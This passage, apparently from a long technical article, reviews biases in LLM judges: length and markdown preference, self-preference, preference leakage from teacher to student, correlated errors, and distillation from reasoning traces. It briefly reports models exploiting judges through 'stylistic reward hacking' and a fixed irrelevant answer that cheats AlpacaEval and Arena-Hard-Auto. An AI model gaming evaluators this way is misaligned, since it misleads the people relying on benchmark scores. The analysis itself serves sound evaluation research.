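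Feuer and colleagues report that one of their 8-billion-parameter models ranked above GPT-4. They attribute this to long, didactic and blandly polite answers, and call the behaviour "stylistic reward hacking". Li and colleagues' leaderboard lists the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 37.9, slightly below the best Magpie model at 40.8, and Meta's own chat version of Llama 3 8B at 20.6. Few people who used these models for difficult work would have ranked an 8-billion-parameter model above GPT-4.

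This comparison is more informative than the 0.999 correlation because SOS-Bench measures substance independently of the judge. The Magpie student may still have been better at the kinds of requests in Arena-Hard-Auto, most of which have no answer key.

### Correcting AlpacaEval for length

AlpacaEval, another popular benchmark with an LLM judge, has 805 fairly simple instructions. GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, it estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

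Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tried to estimate what this win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. They fitted the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression of three parts:

P(m beats b on x) = σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b)γₓ )

The first part is the difference in general quality between the tested model m and the baseline b. In the second part, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of such differences, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. The function tanh levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The third part allows for the difficulty γₓ of each instruction x, since a model may do relatively better on hard instructions than on easy ones. After estimating these quantities, Dubois and colleagues set the length part to zero and averaged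 the resulting probabilities over all 805 instructions.

To see how well this worked, they asked several models to be as concise or as detailed as possible:

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
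| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on how much it wrote. The correction reduced this range from 41 points to 10. Concise answers still scored lower afterwards, perhaps rightly, because some may have left out useful information.

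The correction also changed the order of the leaderboard. A fine-tuned Mistral model that picked the best of 16 attempts had a win rate of 34.9%, ahead of GPT-4's 23.6%. Its answers were almost twice as long as GPT-4's. After correction, its win rate fell to 30.0% and GPT-4's rose to 38.1%. In general, models from the large companies rose, and openly available models that developers had trained on preferences fell the most. Dubois and colleagues think such models may have exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

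The corrected ranking matched Chatbot Arena's more closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94. With 38 models, an improvement of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Dubois and colleagues also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena's votes are an imperfect standard.

The method corrects only for length. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could also include terms for lists or other features. But like style control for human votes, these terms can't separate a teacher from a student that has copied its style. The corrections also don't protect a benchmark against outright cheating. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a single fixed answer with no relevant content could score near the top of both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard-Auto.

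### Markdown and hype in 2026

Newer judges have lost some of the old biases. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) tested five models from four companies, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. When both answers were identical, none of the five had more than a slight preference for the first. Three still favoured padded answers, but GPT-4o was neutral and Claude mildly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

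The preference for markdown was much stronger. Soumik gave the judges 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose. An unbiased judge should have called these ties. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose:

| Judge | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
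| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. To check this, Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs, and they preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the model judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. With 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction by chance. A rate of 97% is clearly outside that range, but 73% is not, and two people can't represent readers in general. The evidence for a strong bias is therefore good for some of these judges and weak for others.

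A judge's preference for confident or grand language is more worrying, because such language doesn't help the reader. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, August 2026) studied this preference with 600 research ideas from papers at two machine-learning conferences. The language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote variants of each idea, for 15 versions in all. Some variants changed only the presentation, for example by adding visionary framing or overconfident claims. Others changed the substance by removing the supporting content, introducing a logical flaw or adding useful detail.

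The judges gave a higher score to the idea with more substance in only 50.4% of comparisons. Ji and colleagues counted ties as failures, and a judge that scores ideas on a coarse scale will produce many ties. The 50.4% therefore means that the judges often gave both ideas the same score, not that they were as likely to prefer the worse idea as the better one. When a strong idea in plain language competed with a weak one in persuasive language, the strong idea scored higher 55.4% of the time.

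Ji and colleagues also trained a separate model to give the judge a description of each text's style and a warning against rewarding rhetoric. This raised the two figures to 75.9% and 89.9% but barely reduced how much scores changed with style alone, from 0.566 to 0.501 points. The warnings apparently did more to help the judge detect substance than to reduce the effect of style on its scores. They may also work less well on ordinary writing than on the kinds of rewriting in the benchmark.

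### What happens inside a judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (July 2026), Xu, Li and colleagues found a more systematic reason than unstable verdicts for judges' scores to change with style. They gave seven judges answers to 4,500 questions, with and without cues that should not affect the score. Some cues changed the style by adding filler phrases, scholarly words or academic citations. Others were labels, such as a note that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful.

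In three openly available models, the researchers could also record the hidden state h, the long list of numbers that a model computes at each layer as it reads. They found that each type of cue moved the hidden state in a characteristic direction v. They then changed the hidden state themselves:

h′ = h + αv

With a positive α, the judge scored an unaltered answer as if the cue were there. With a negative α, it gave an answer with the cue about the same score as the original answer without it. Moving the hidden state equally far in a random direction had at most about a tenth of the effect. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between style and scores, because the researchers intervened on the judge itself. They add that it doesn't prove that a judge normally arrives at biased scores this way.

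The judge's hidden states also helped predict which judgments a cue would spoil, even on benchmarks the predictor had never seen. Given one spoiled judgment and one sound one, the predictor could tell them apart 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text. An evaluator could use the predictor to flag doubtful verdicts, but only with access to the judge's hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

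### How reliable the bias measurements are

Most of these experiments depend on rewriting an answer without changing its meaning, but a judge may react to accidental changes introduced by the rewriting. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) studied a related task, in which judges looked for social stereotypes in short texts rather than for the better answer. It reported that typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation made judges change their labels, and that changes from "neutral" to "biased" outnumbered the reverse by up to 120 to 1. An evaluator who did not know this would have overestimated the bias in the texts.

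With a realistic mixture of noise, GPT-5.4 changed its label on 2.1% of the texts and Llama 3.1 8B on 12.3%. Xu and colleagues used the Llama model for most of their work on hidden states, so their results may exaggerate how easily a stronger judge's score would change. Ji and colleagues' style measure can also exaggerate bias. It averages the absolute difference between a judge's scores for a restyled idea and a paraphrased one, so random fluctuations in the scores add to the measured bias even if they favour neither style.

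*Ask Which, Not How Good*, a 2026 paper on benchmarks scored by LLMs, found that LLM judges were more consistent with themselves than human experts were, and far more so than crowd workers. Consistency is useful, but it doesn't rule out bias, since a judge that always prefers markdown is also consistent. The paper also found that when ten leading models were compared, the identity of the model accounted for only 1.9% to 4.2% of the variation in scores on three of the four prompt sets. Judges may therefore be of little help in separating models of similar ability.

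Judges also resist some superficial tricks. When Feuer and colleagues added references to a model's answers to make them look more authoritative, the model's score fell by almost half, and GPT-4o-mini often called the citations unnecessary.

Judges can also expose an imitation model if the prompts are hard enough. On LMSYS's 80 questions, GPT-4 rated Vicuna-13B at least as good as ChatGPT 45% of the time. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the larger Vicuna-33B won only 8.6% of comparisons with the GPT-4 baseline, while three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT, won between 18.9% and 24.8%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Vicuna-33B would beat those models in only 22% to 29% of direct comparisons. The two tests differ in more than difficulty, since Arena-Hard-Auto used a newer judge and didn't count ties as successes. But Li and colleagues found that for three other pairs of models,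 the stronger model's lead grew as the prompts became more demanding.

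## When the judge is related to the teacher

An LLM judge that rewards style may overrate any student that writes well. It may overrate the student further if it is the student's teacher or a relative of the teacher, because the judge may favor the habits the student has copied. This is common because developers want the best available model both to write their training data and to score the result. The teacher and the judge have often both been GPT-4 or one of its relatives, as with Vicuna.

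### Self-preference and preference leakage

LLM judges tend to favour their own answers, which researchers call self-preference. A judge's own answers may be better, so a fair test compares how it ranks its own answer with how other judges rank it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) made this comparison for medical questions and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than other judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so the judges were mostly reacting to the text.

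A student model picks up its teacher's openings, layouts and turns of phrase. When the teacher acts as judge, it therefore scores answers that resemble its own. If judges give higher scores to text like their own, the student should benefit.

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025; later published at ICLR 2026) named this effect. In the paper's definition, preference leakage occurs when a judge related to the student's teacher scores the student more highly than an equally capable, unrelated judge would. The name recalls data leakage, in which test questions get into a model's training data.

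### The preference leakage score

Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts. For each set of answers, the researchers fine-tuned one student from Mistral-7B and another from Qwen-2.5-14B. They used versions of these base models that had only been pre-trained, so that no earlier teacher's style would interfere. All three teachers then judged every pair of students built from the same base model, comparing their answers to prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval.

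Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and let AVGᵢ be the average of the two teachers' win rates for that student:

AVGᵢ = (WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)) / 2

The preference leakage score measures how far each teacher's verdict on its own student lies above that average:

PLS(i, j) = ½ × [ (WR(i, i) − AVGᵢ) / AVGᵢ + (WR(j, j) − AVGⱼ) / AVGⱼ ]

Suppose each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does. Each student's average is 50%, each fraction is (60 − 50)/50, and the score is 20%. The formula compares two judges' ratings of the same student, so a student does not raise the score just by being better and winning with both judges.

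On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons against Gemini's student when GPT-4o judged, but 36.8% when Gemini judged. The choice of judge reversed the result. The score for this pair was 18.4%.

The table gives the scores averaged over both benchmarks, including later runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a fourth teacher and judge:

| Teachers that also judged | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
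|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini and Claude | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama and Claude | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Four of the six pairs show clear leakage and two show practically none. A score near zero means the two judges gave similar verdicts, which doesn't prove either was neutral. If GPT-4o and Llama both rate the same features highly, they could both overrate the same student without affecting the score.

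Human judgments provide a baseline for the model judges. Three annotators compared the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini on 100 AlpacaEval questions and preferred GPT-4o's student 53% of the time. On the same questions, GPT-4o preferred its own student 58% of the time, Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student 40% of the time, and Llama, which had taught neither, preferred it 49% of the time. The annotators' and Llama's figures fell between those of the two teachers, as one would expect if each teacher favored its own student. But with 100 questions, the human figure could be off by about 10 points either way, so only Gemini's figure clearly differs from it.

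A score's sign is more informative than its exact size. When the researchers reworded the judge's instructions, the score for this pair rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard-Auto and fell from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. Ties also distort comparisons between the two benchmarks, because only Arena-Hard-Auto allows them. If a student wins 40% with its own teacher judging and 20% with the other, and many of the remaining comparisons are ties, the gap is still 20 points but the score is 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that leakage is higher on Arena-Hard-Auto because its questions are harder, but for this pair of Mistral students the judges' win rates differed by about 18 points on both benchmarks.

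### How close the relationship must be

For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that had written the training data:

| Who wrote the student's training data | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the prompts it was trained on | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering new prompts | 22.3% |
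| A model from the judge's own series | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but a different series | 2.8% |

A model trained on a student's outputs kept nearly all of the advantage, even though it had never seen the judge's own text. An evaluator who checks only who wrote the training data could miss this connection. The advantage shrank much more when the judge was a sister model of the teacher. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro showed less than half as much bias towards their sister models' students, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed hardly any. These last two, older judges may also have been less consistent, which may explain some of their drop because random verdicts pull the score towards zero.

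Developers sometimes train a small, cheap judge on a stronger model's judgments, and the judge can also inherit that teacher's preferences. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that such judges ranked their teacher's answers too highly. A small judge trained on GPT-4's judgments gave credit for vividness and depth of knowledge, which are typical of GPT-4's answers, and missed that an answer was off topic. The bias remained when the researchers kept only training examples on which two teachers agreed on the verdict, so the judge probably learned some of it from the teacher's written comments.

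The training method mattered even more than the family. Supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers gave the score of 23.6%. In another version, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the student on human-written answers, had it write two answers to each prompt, and used the teacher only to pick the better one for preference training (DPO). This gave a score of 5.2%. Showing an untrained student four of the teacher's answers in the prompt gave −2.7%. Preference training passed on little bias even though it teaches the student directly what the judge likes, which suggests that most of the leakage comes from copying the teacher's text.

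Mixing in other data weakens the effect but does not remove it. The researchers replaced some of the teacher's answers with human-written ones or with answers from various other models, keeping the total at 30,000. The score rose with the teacher's share, and they found no share below which leakage clearly stopped.

Small students generally showed more leakage than large ones. The score fell from 26.8% at 1 billion parameters to 23.4% at 8 billion among Llama 3 students, and from 31.8% at 0.6 billion to 25.6% at 14 billion among Qwen 3 students. The trend is uneven, since the highest score, 35.4%, came from the middle of five Qwen 2.5 models. Li and colleagues suggest that a small model may learn only the features that recur constantly in its training data, such as format. This would fit earlier experiments, in which students picked up style before facts.

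### What the judge responds to

A judge might favour its student because it recognises the student's answers. Li and colleagues tested this by asking each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on the judge's output. In a second version, they asked which of two answers did. Guessing would be right half the time. The judges were right 30% to 53% of the time, so they could not identify their students.

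The answers did, however, contain clues to which of the three students had written them. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to sort them by student and was right 82.4% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Llama may also have been able to tell the answers apart but attributed them to the wrong model, since it was right only 30% of the time in the paired test, where guessing would give 50%.

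To find out which features the judges liked, the researchers had another model, Qwen-3-8B, rewrite the answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the content. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available, as a judge:

| Answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed (tone, rhythm) | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
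| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording removed (synonyms, phrase order) | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini but reduced it by less than a quarter between Llama and Gemini. Changing only the wording removed over a third of the leakage between GPT and Gemini, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that wording matters little holds only for Llama and Gemini. The same model also produced every rewritten answer, which may have made the students sound more alike whatever it was told to remove. The test supports style as a cause but doesn't establish how much each feature contributes. The researchers never removed style, format and wording together, so it is also unclear how much bias would remain if they had.

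If style is the main cause, leakage should be lowest where an answer is clearly right or wrong. Mathematics did have the lowest score, about 8%. Programming had the highest, about 31%, even though one can often check code by running it. Li and colleagues count programming as subjective because a task can have several good solutions. They then write that leakage is more significant on objective questions, presumably by mistake, since this contradicts their results and their own paragraph heading.

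### Judges and models of the same family

Later experiments have mostly studied whether judges favour models from their own family, without training any students. The most careful, *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), used four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Every family judged every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge scored its own answers.

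How much more often a judge picks its own family than the others depends on the quality of the answers as well as on favouritism. By this measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi not at all, but the measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, so any judge would have picked Qwen more often. When the researchers instead compared different judges' support for the same family, as the preference leakage score does for students, Qwen and Yi each gave their own family an extra 7.6 points, Gemma gave 8.4 and Llama 3.4. Adding human verdicts on the answers as a control did not reduce the effect.

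Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each answer was to the judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, which corresponds to typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. When the statistical model accounted for predictability, the same-family coefficient shrank by 61%. Judges may therefore prefer text that is familiar to them. This would apply strongly to a student, which is trained to make the teacher's text more probable. The researchers warn that the 61% is not the share of the same-family effect that familiarity causes, because good answers may also be easier to predict. They also note that they did not test leakage through training data.

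Other results are mixed. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges that also process images, nine of the 12 pairings of a Qwen-based judge with a different Qwen-based model showed a preference. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured smaller models of their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on those of its own family. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no family preference after subtracting human scores and the effects shared by all outside judges. The child-safety benchmark *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern either.

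These differences are not surprising if the bias is only a few points and depends on the task. They also fit the small scores Li and colleagues found for judges that were only related to the teacher. The large scores came from judges whose own text, or whose students' text, was in the training data. There is still little evidence from later, independent experiments of that kind.

### Judges that share a model's mistakes

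A judge may also overrate a model because both believe the same wrong things. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this kind of similarity. Two accurate models agree often just because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected by chance. Their measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), is

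κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement c_obs is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. For one question it is the sum of p₁(o) × p₂(o) over all options o, and CAPA uses the average over all questions. The expected agreement is

c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and n is the number of options. The second term covers agreement on a wrong option, assuming that each model spreads its errors evenly.

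For example, suppose two models both give the correct option a probability of 70% on average, and every question has ten options. They should agree 50% of the time by chance (0.49 + 0.09/9). If they agree 65% of the time, κ is 0.15/0.50, or 0.3. A κ of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

Goel and colleagues gave 39 models the same 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions twice, once as multiple choice and once with free answers. They used the multiple-choice results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges then marked the free answers right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

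Across all models, judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this reflects ability, because good models resemble good judges. After the researchers controlled for each model's multiple-choice accuracy, all nine correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant. The control is imperfect, since a model's accuracy may differ between choosing an option and writing an answer. The effect also appeared with models outside the judge's own family, so choosing a judge from another company may not avoid it.

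*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how the inflation arises. The researchers scored models using a judge's own answers as the key. Wrong answers that match the judge's then count as correct, and models get no credit for correctly answering questions the judge got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. As a result, judges overestimated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated stronger ones.

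A student is usually weaker than its teacher and may have learned some of the teacher's errors, so a teacher that marks without an answer key could overrate it in this way too. The size of this effect is uncertain because neither study trained students on a judge's answers. A student that mainly copied style may make its base model's mistakes rather than its teacher's.

### Evidence from leaderboards

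Li and colleagues looked for preference leakage on a public leaderboard by comparing AlpacaEval, where a GPT-4 model judges, with Chatbot Arena, where people vote. Among the models on both lists, three versions of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, while the GPT-4 model that served as judge ranked one place higher. They take this as a sign that leakage can matter more than self-preference in practice.

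This evidence is very thin. It compares a gain of four places by three closely related models with a gain of one place by a single model, on lists of about 40. Vicuna's training data came from ChatGPT, but the judge was a later GPT-4 model. In the controlled experiment, judges from a different model series by the same company showed a leakage score of only 2.8%. Vicuna could also have risen for other reasons, such as AlpacaEval's simpler prompts.

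Preference leakage explains less about the 2023 claims of parity than it might seem to. When GPT-4 compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, both models were related to the judge, so any bias towards ChatGPT's style would have helped ChatGPT as well as Vicuna. The bias matters more when a student competes with models unrelated to the judge, as on most leaderboards.

### Correcting or replacing the judge

Li and colleagues tried several remedies on comparisons that people had already judged, with GPT-4 as the judge. They call GPT-4's side of a comparison the target and measure

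error bias = P(judge picks target | people picked the other) − P(judge picks the other | people picked target)

A judge that makes mistakes equally often in both directions scores 0, however many it makes.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warn the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Have the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Subtract one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
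| Subtract an estimate based on similar comparisons ("contextual calibration") | 7.3 |

Only contextual calibration helped much, and it needs a separate set of comparisons to estimate the bias in each kind of situation. The paper also leaves unclear which bias calibration reduced. According to the main text, the comparisons each included an answer from one of GPT-4's students, but according to the appendix, they were between GPT-4's own answers and its students' answers. If the appendix is right, calibration would have reduced self-preference. The fact that paraphrasing failed is also hard to reconcile with the earlier test, in which rewriting the answers reduced leakage.

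Retraining the judge may also help. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that fine-tuning reduced self-preference in two Llama judges, and did so most when the training data came from people.

It is simpler to choose a judge with no known connection to the student. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small students that summarise and classify articles, excluded the families of both teacher and student from its panel of three judges. The judges compared each answer with the original article, not with the teacher's answer. Comparing it with the teacher's answer would have rewarded mimicry. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) applied the same principle to training by using one judge to train and tune its models and another only for the final evaluation.

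A panel helps only if its members are independent enough. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge from the same family as a contestant reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of leading judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as between two Gemini judges. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading judge and an openly available one, though the more independent panels did not always give the most accurate majority verdict.

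All of these precautions require the evaluator to know which model was the teacher, and many developers do not disclose their training data. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that identifying a teacher from the student alone was very difficult, but became manageable with an earlier generation of the same model for comparison.

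## Students trained on reasoning traces

The student models of 2023 learned mostly from finished answers, which for hard problems leave out most of the working, such as the calculations, the checks and the approaches that failed. A student that learns to produce only the result may therefore not learn the method. Even if it does, it may not be able to do enough computation to apply the method, because a language model can do only a limited amount before each token.

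Within weeks of the Berkeley study, Microsoft presented Orca, a student model that was an early attempt to pass on more of the stronger model's reasoning. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) notes that Orca learned from explanations that larger models had written. Developers later trained students on complete reasoning traces, usually keeping only those that ended in a correct answer.

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write this filter as a formula. For each problem x with a known answer y, the teacher produces a trace r̂ and an answer ŷ. The training set is

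D = { (x, r̂, ŷ) : ŷ = y }

and the student learns to predict the trace and the answer token by token, with the same loss as before. That loss still takes no account of truth, but the filter does. It works only where the developer has an answer key or can run code, so the training data lean towards mathematics and programming, which are also what many ground-truth benchmarks test. It also checks only the final answer, so a trace that reaches the right result through a faulty step stays in.

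### The students of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known students of this kind come from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes how it first trained a very large model by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for putting them in the required format. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and each attempt i received the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

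where rᵢ is its own reward. Training made the better-than-average attempts more likely. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach.

After more training stages, this work produced DeepSeek-R1, the teacher. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek had a model write several candidate traces, kept the best and mixed in other material, for about 800,000 examples in all. DeepSeek then fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 such examples, without any reinforcement learning. For comparison, it also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone:

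| Test | Reinforcement learning only, 32B | Trained on R1's traces, 32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |
| Average | 58.45 | 71.55 | 78.6 |

The student trained on traces closed about two thirds of the gap between the other student and DeepSeek-R1. AIME, which has only 30 problems, accounts for half of the difference between the two students, but the programming gain is also large. These results show that a student can pick up much of a far larger model's skill from text alone. They don't show that imitation is better than reinforcement learning in general, because the larger model that produced the traces had itself learned by trial and error.

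The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more in some subjects than in others. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in competition mathematics (28.9% to 9.3% on AIME). But it was well behind GPT-4o in science (33.8% to 49.9% on GPQA) and programming (16.9% to 32.9% on LiveCodeBench).

A student might also improve only because it more reliably finds solutions that its base model could already find occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) tested this by giving models up to 256 attempts at each problem. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's traces could solve problems beyond its base model's ability, while a version trained by reinforcement learning could not. The study concludes that the traces introduced new patterns of reasoning.

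### How much of the gain is format

These comparisons don't show whether the traces themselves helped or whether any text from such a strong teacher would have helped as much. Boizard and colleagues tested this by having one teacher, Qwen3-235B, answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and with it off. They trained students of five sizes on each set of answers. After training on 1.3 million general prompts, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 45.0 on open-ended mathematics without traces and 66.3 with them.

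Traces helped in 28 of the 40 combinations of student size, training data and type of test. Most of the exceptions involved the smallest students or training on mathematics alone. For a student with half a billion parameters trained only on mathematics, traces lowered the score on general open-ended questions from 31.8 to 8.2. Traces are 5 to 20 times as long as ordinary answers. For the same computing budget, a developer could usually do as well or better by training a larger student on answers without traces.

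Even a real gain from traces need not consist of anything the student learned about the subject. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that had already seen a great deal of mathematics, on only ten worked solutions. They then damaged the solutions in various ways and trained it again:

| Ten training examples | Average over five mathematics tests |
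|---|---|
| None (base model) | 37.8 |
| Correct worked solutions | 64.0 |
| Worked solutions with wrong answers | 62.6 |
| Steps out of order | 52.4 |
| Garbled characters | 51.6 |
| Mismatched solutions | 46.7 |
| Final answers only | 8.3 |

Ten examples can't teach a model much mathematics, and training on ten with wrong answers worked nearly as well as training on ten with right ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly teaches the format of a step-by-step solution, which is convincing for this base model.

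The format of training examples can affect accuracy as well as appearance. The model that learned to give only final answers scored 8.3, far below the base model, probably because it no longer worked through its calculations in writing. The content of the examples also mattered, since training on mismatched solutions led to a score 17 points lower than training on correct ones.

### A student that learned chemistry

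Testing whether traces can pass on more than format is easier with a task that the student can hardly do. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Stanford, uses the prediction of chemical reactions. The model reads the starting molecules in SMILES, which represents a molecule as a string of characters, and must write the main product. Its answer counts only if it exactly matches the recorded product after software converts both to a standard form. The data are reactions from US patents, with 40,000 for training and 5,000 for the test.

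The teacher was Kimi K3, a large model with openly available parameters. The researchers showed it each training reaction together with the product, so it only had to explain a known result. They fine-tuned two students on these traces, each followed by the recorded product. They then trained each student in two further stages without the teacher, first mainly on the student's own correct attempts and then with preference training on pairs of a correct and an incorrect attempt.

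| Stage | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.2% | 26.3% |
| After the teacher's traces | 31.0% | 79.0% |
| After its own correct attempts | 38.9% | 79.3% |
| After preference training | 42.8% | 79.6% |

Learning the required format cannot explain the smaller student's gain. When the researchers put eight worked examples in the model's prompt instead of training it, the model used the format in 89% of the outputs it finished, but only 2% of its answers were right. Over half of its valid answers repeated the starting material. Some of the trained student's later progress is less certain, because it often stated its answer without closing its reasoning section. Under a stricter scoring rule, its final accuracy is 34.9%, and the last stage adds almost nothing.

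The teacher, Kimi K3, scored 57.4%, more than 20 points below the larger student. But the student had trained on 40,000 reactions from the same dataset, while Kimi K3 was tested without such training. The dataset also often omits the chemical that drives a reaction, and in those cases Kimi K3 tended to predict no reaction. The students therefore partly learned how this dataset records reactions. Training also made the larger student more concise; before it, the model had reached an answer within the length limit less than half of the time.

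The comparison between the two students is more informative because both learned from identical traces. The smaller one almost never predicted the formation of heterocycles (rings containing an element other than carbon). After the first stage, the larger one predicted 42.7% of these reactions correctly. Aneesh and colleagues infer that the base model, not the traces, had limited the smaller student. The two base models differ in pre-training as well as size, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

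### What else the chemistry student copied

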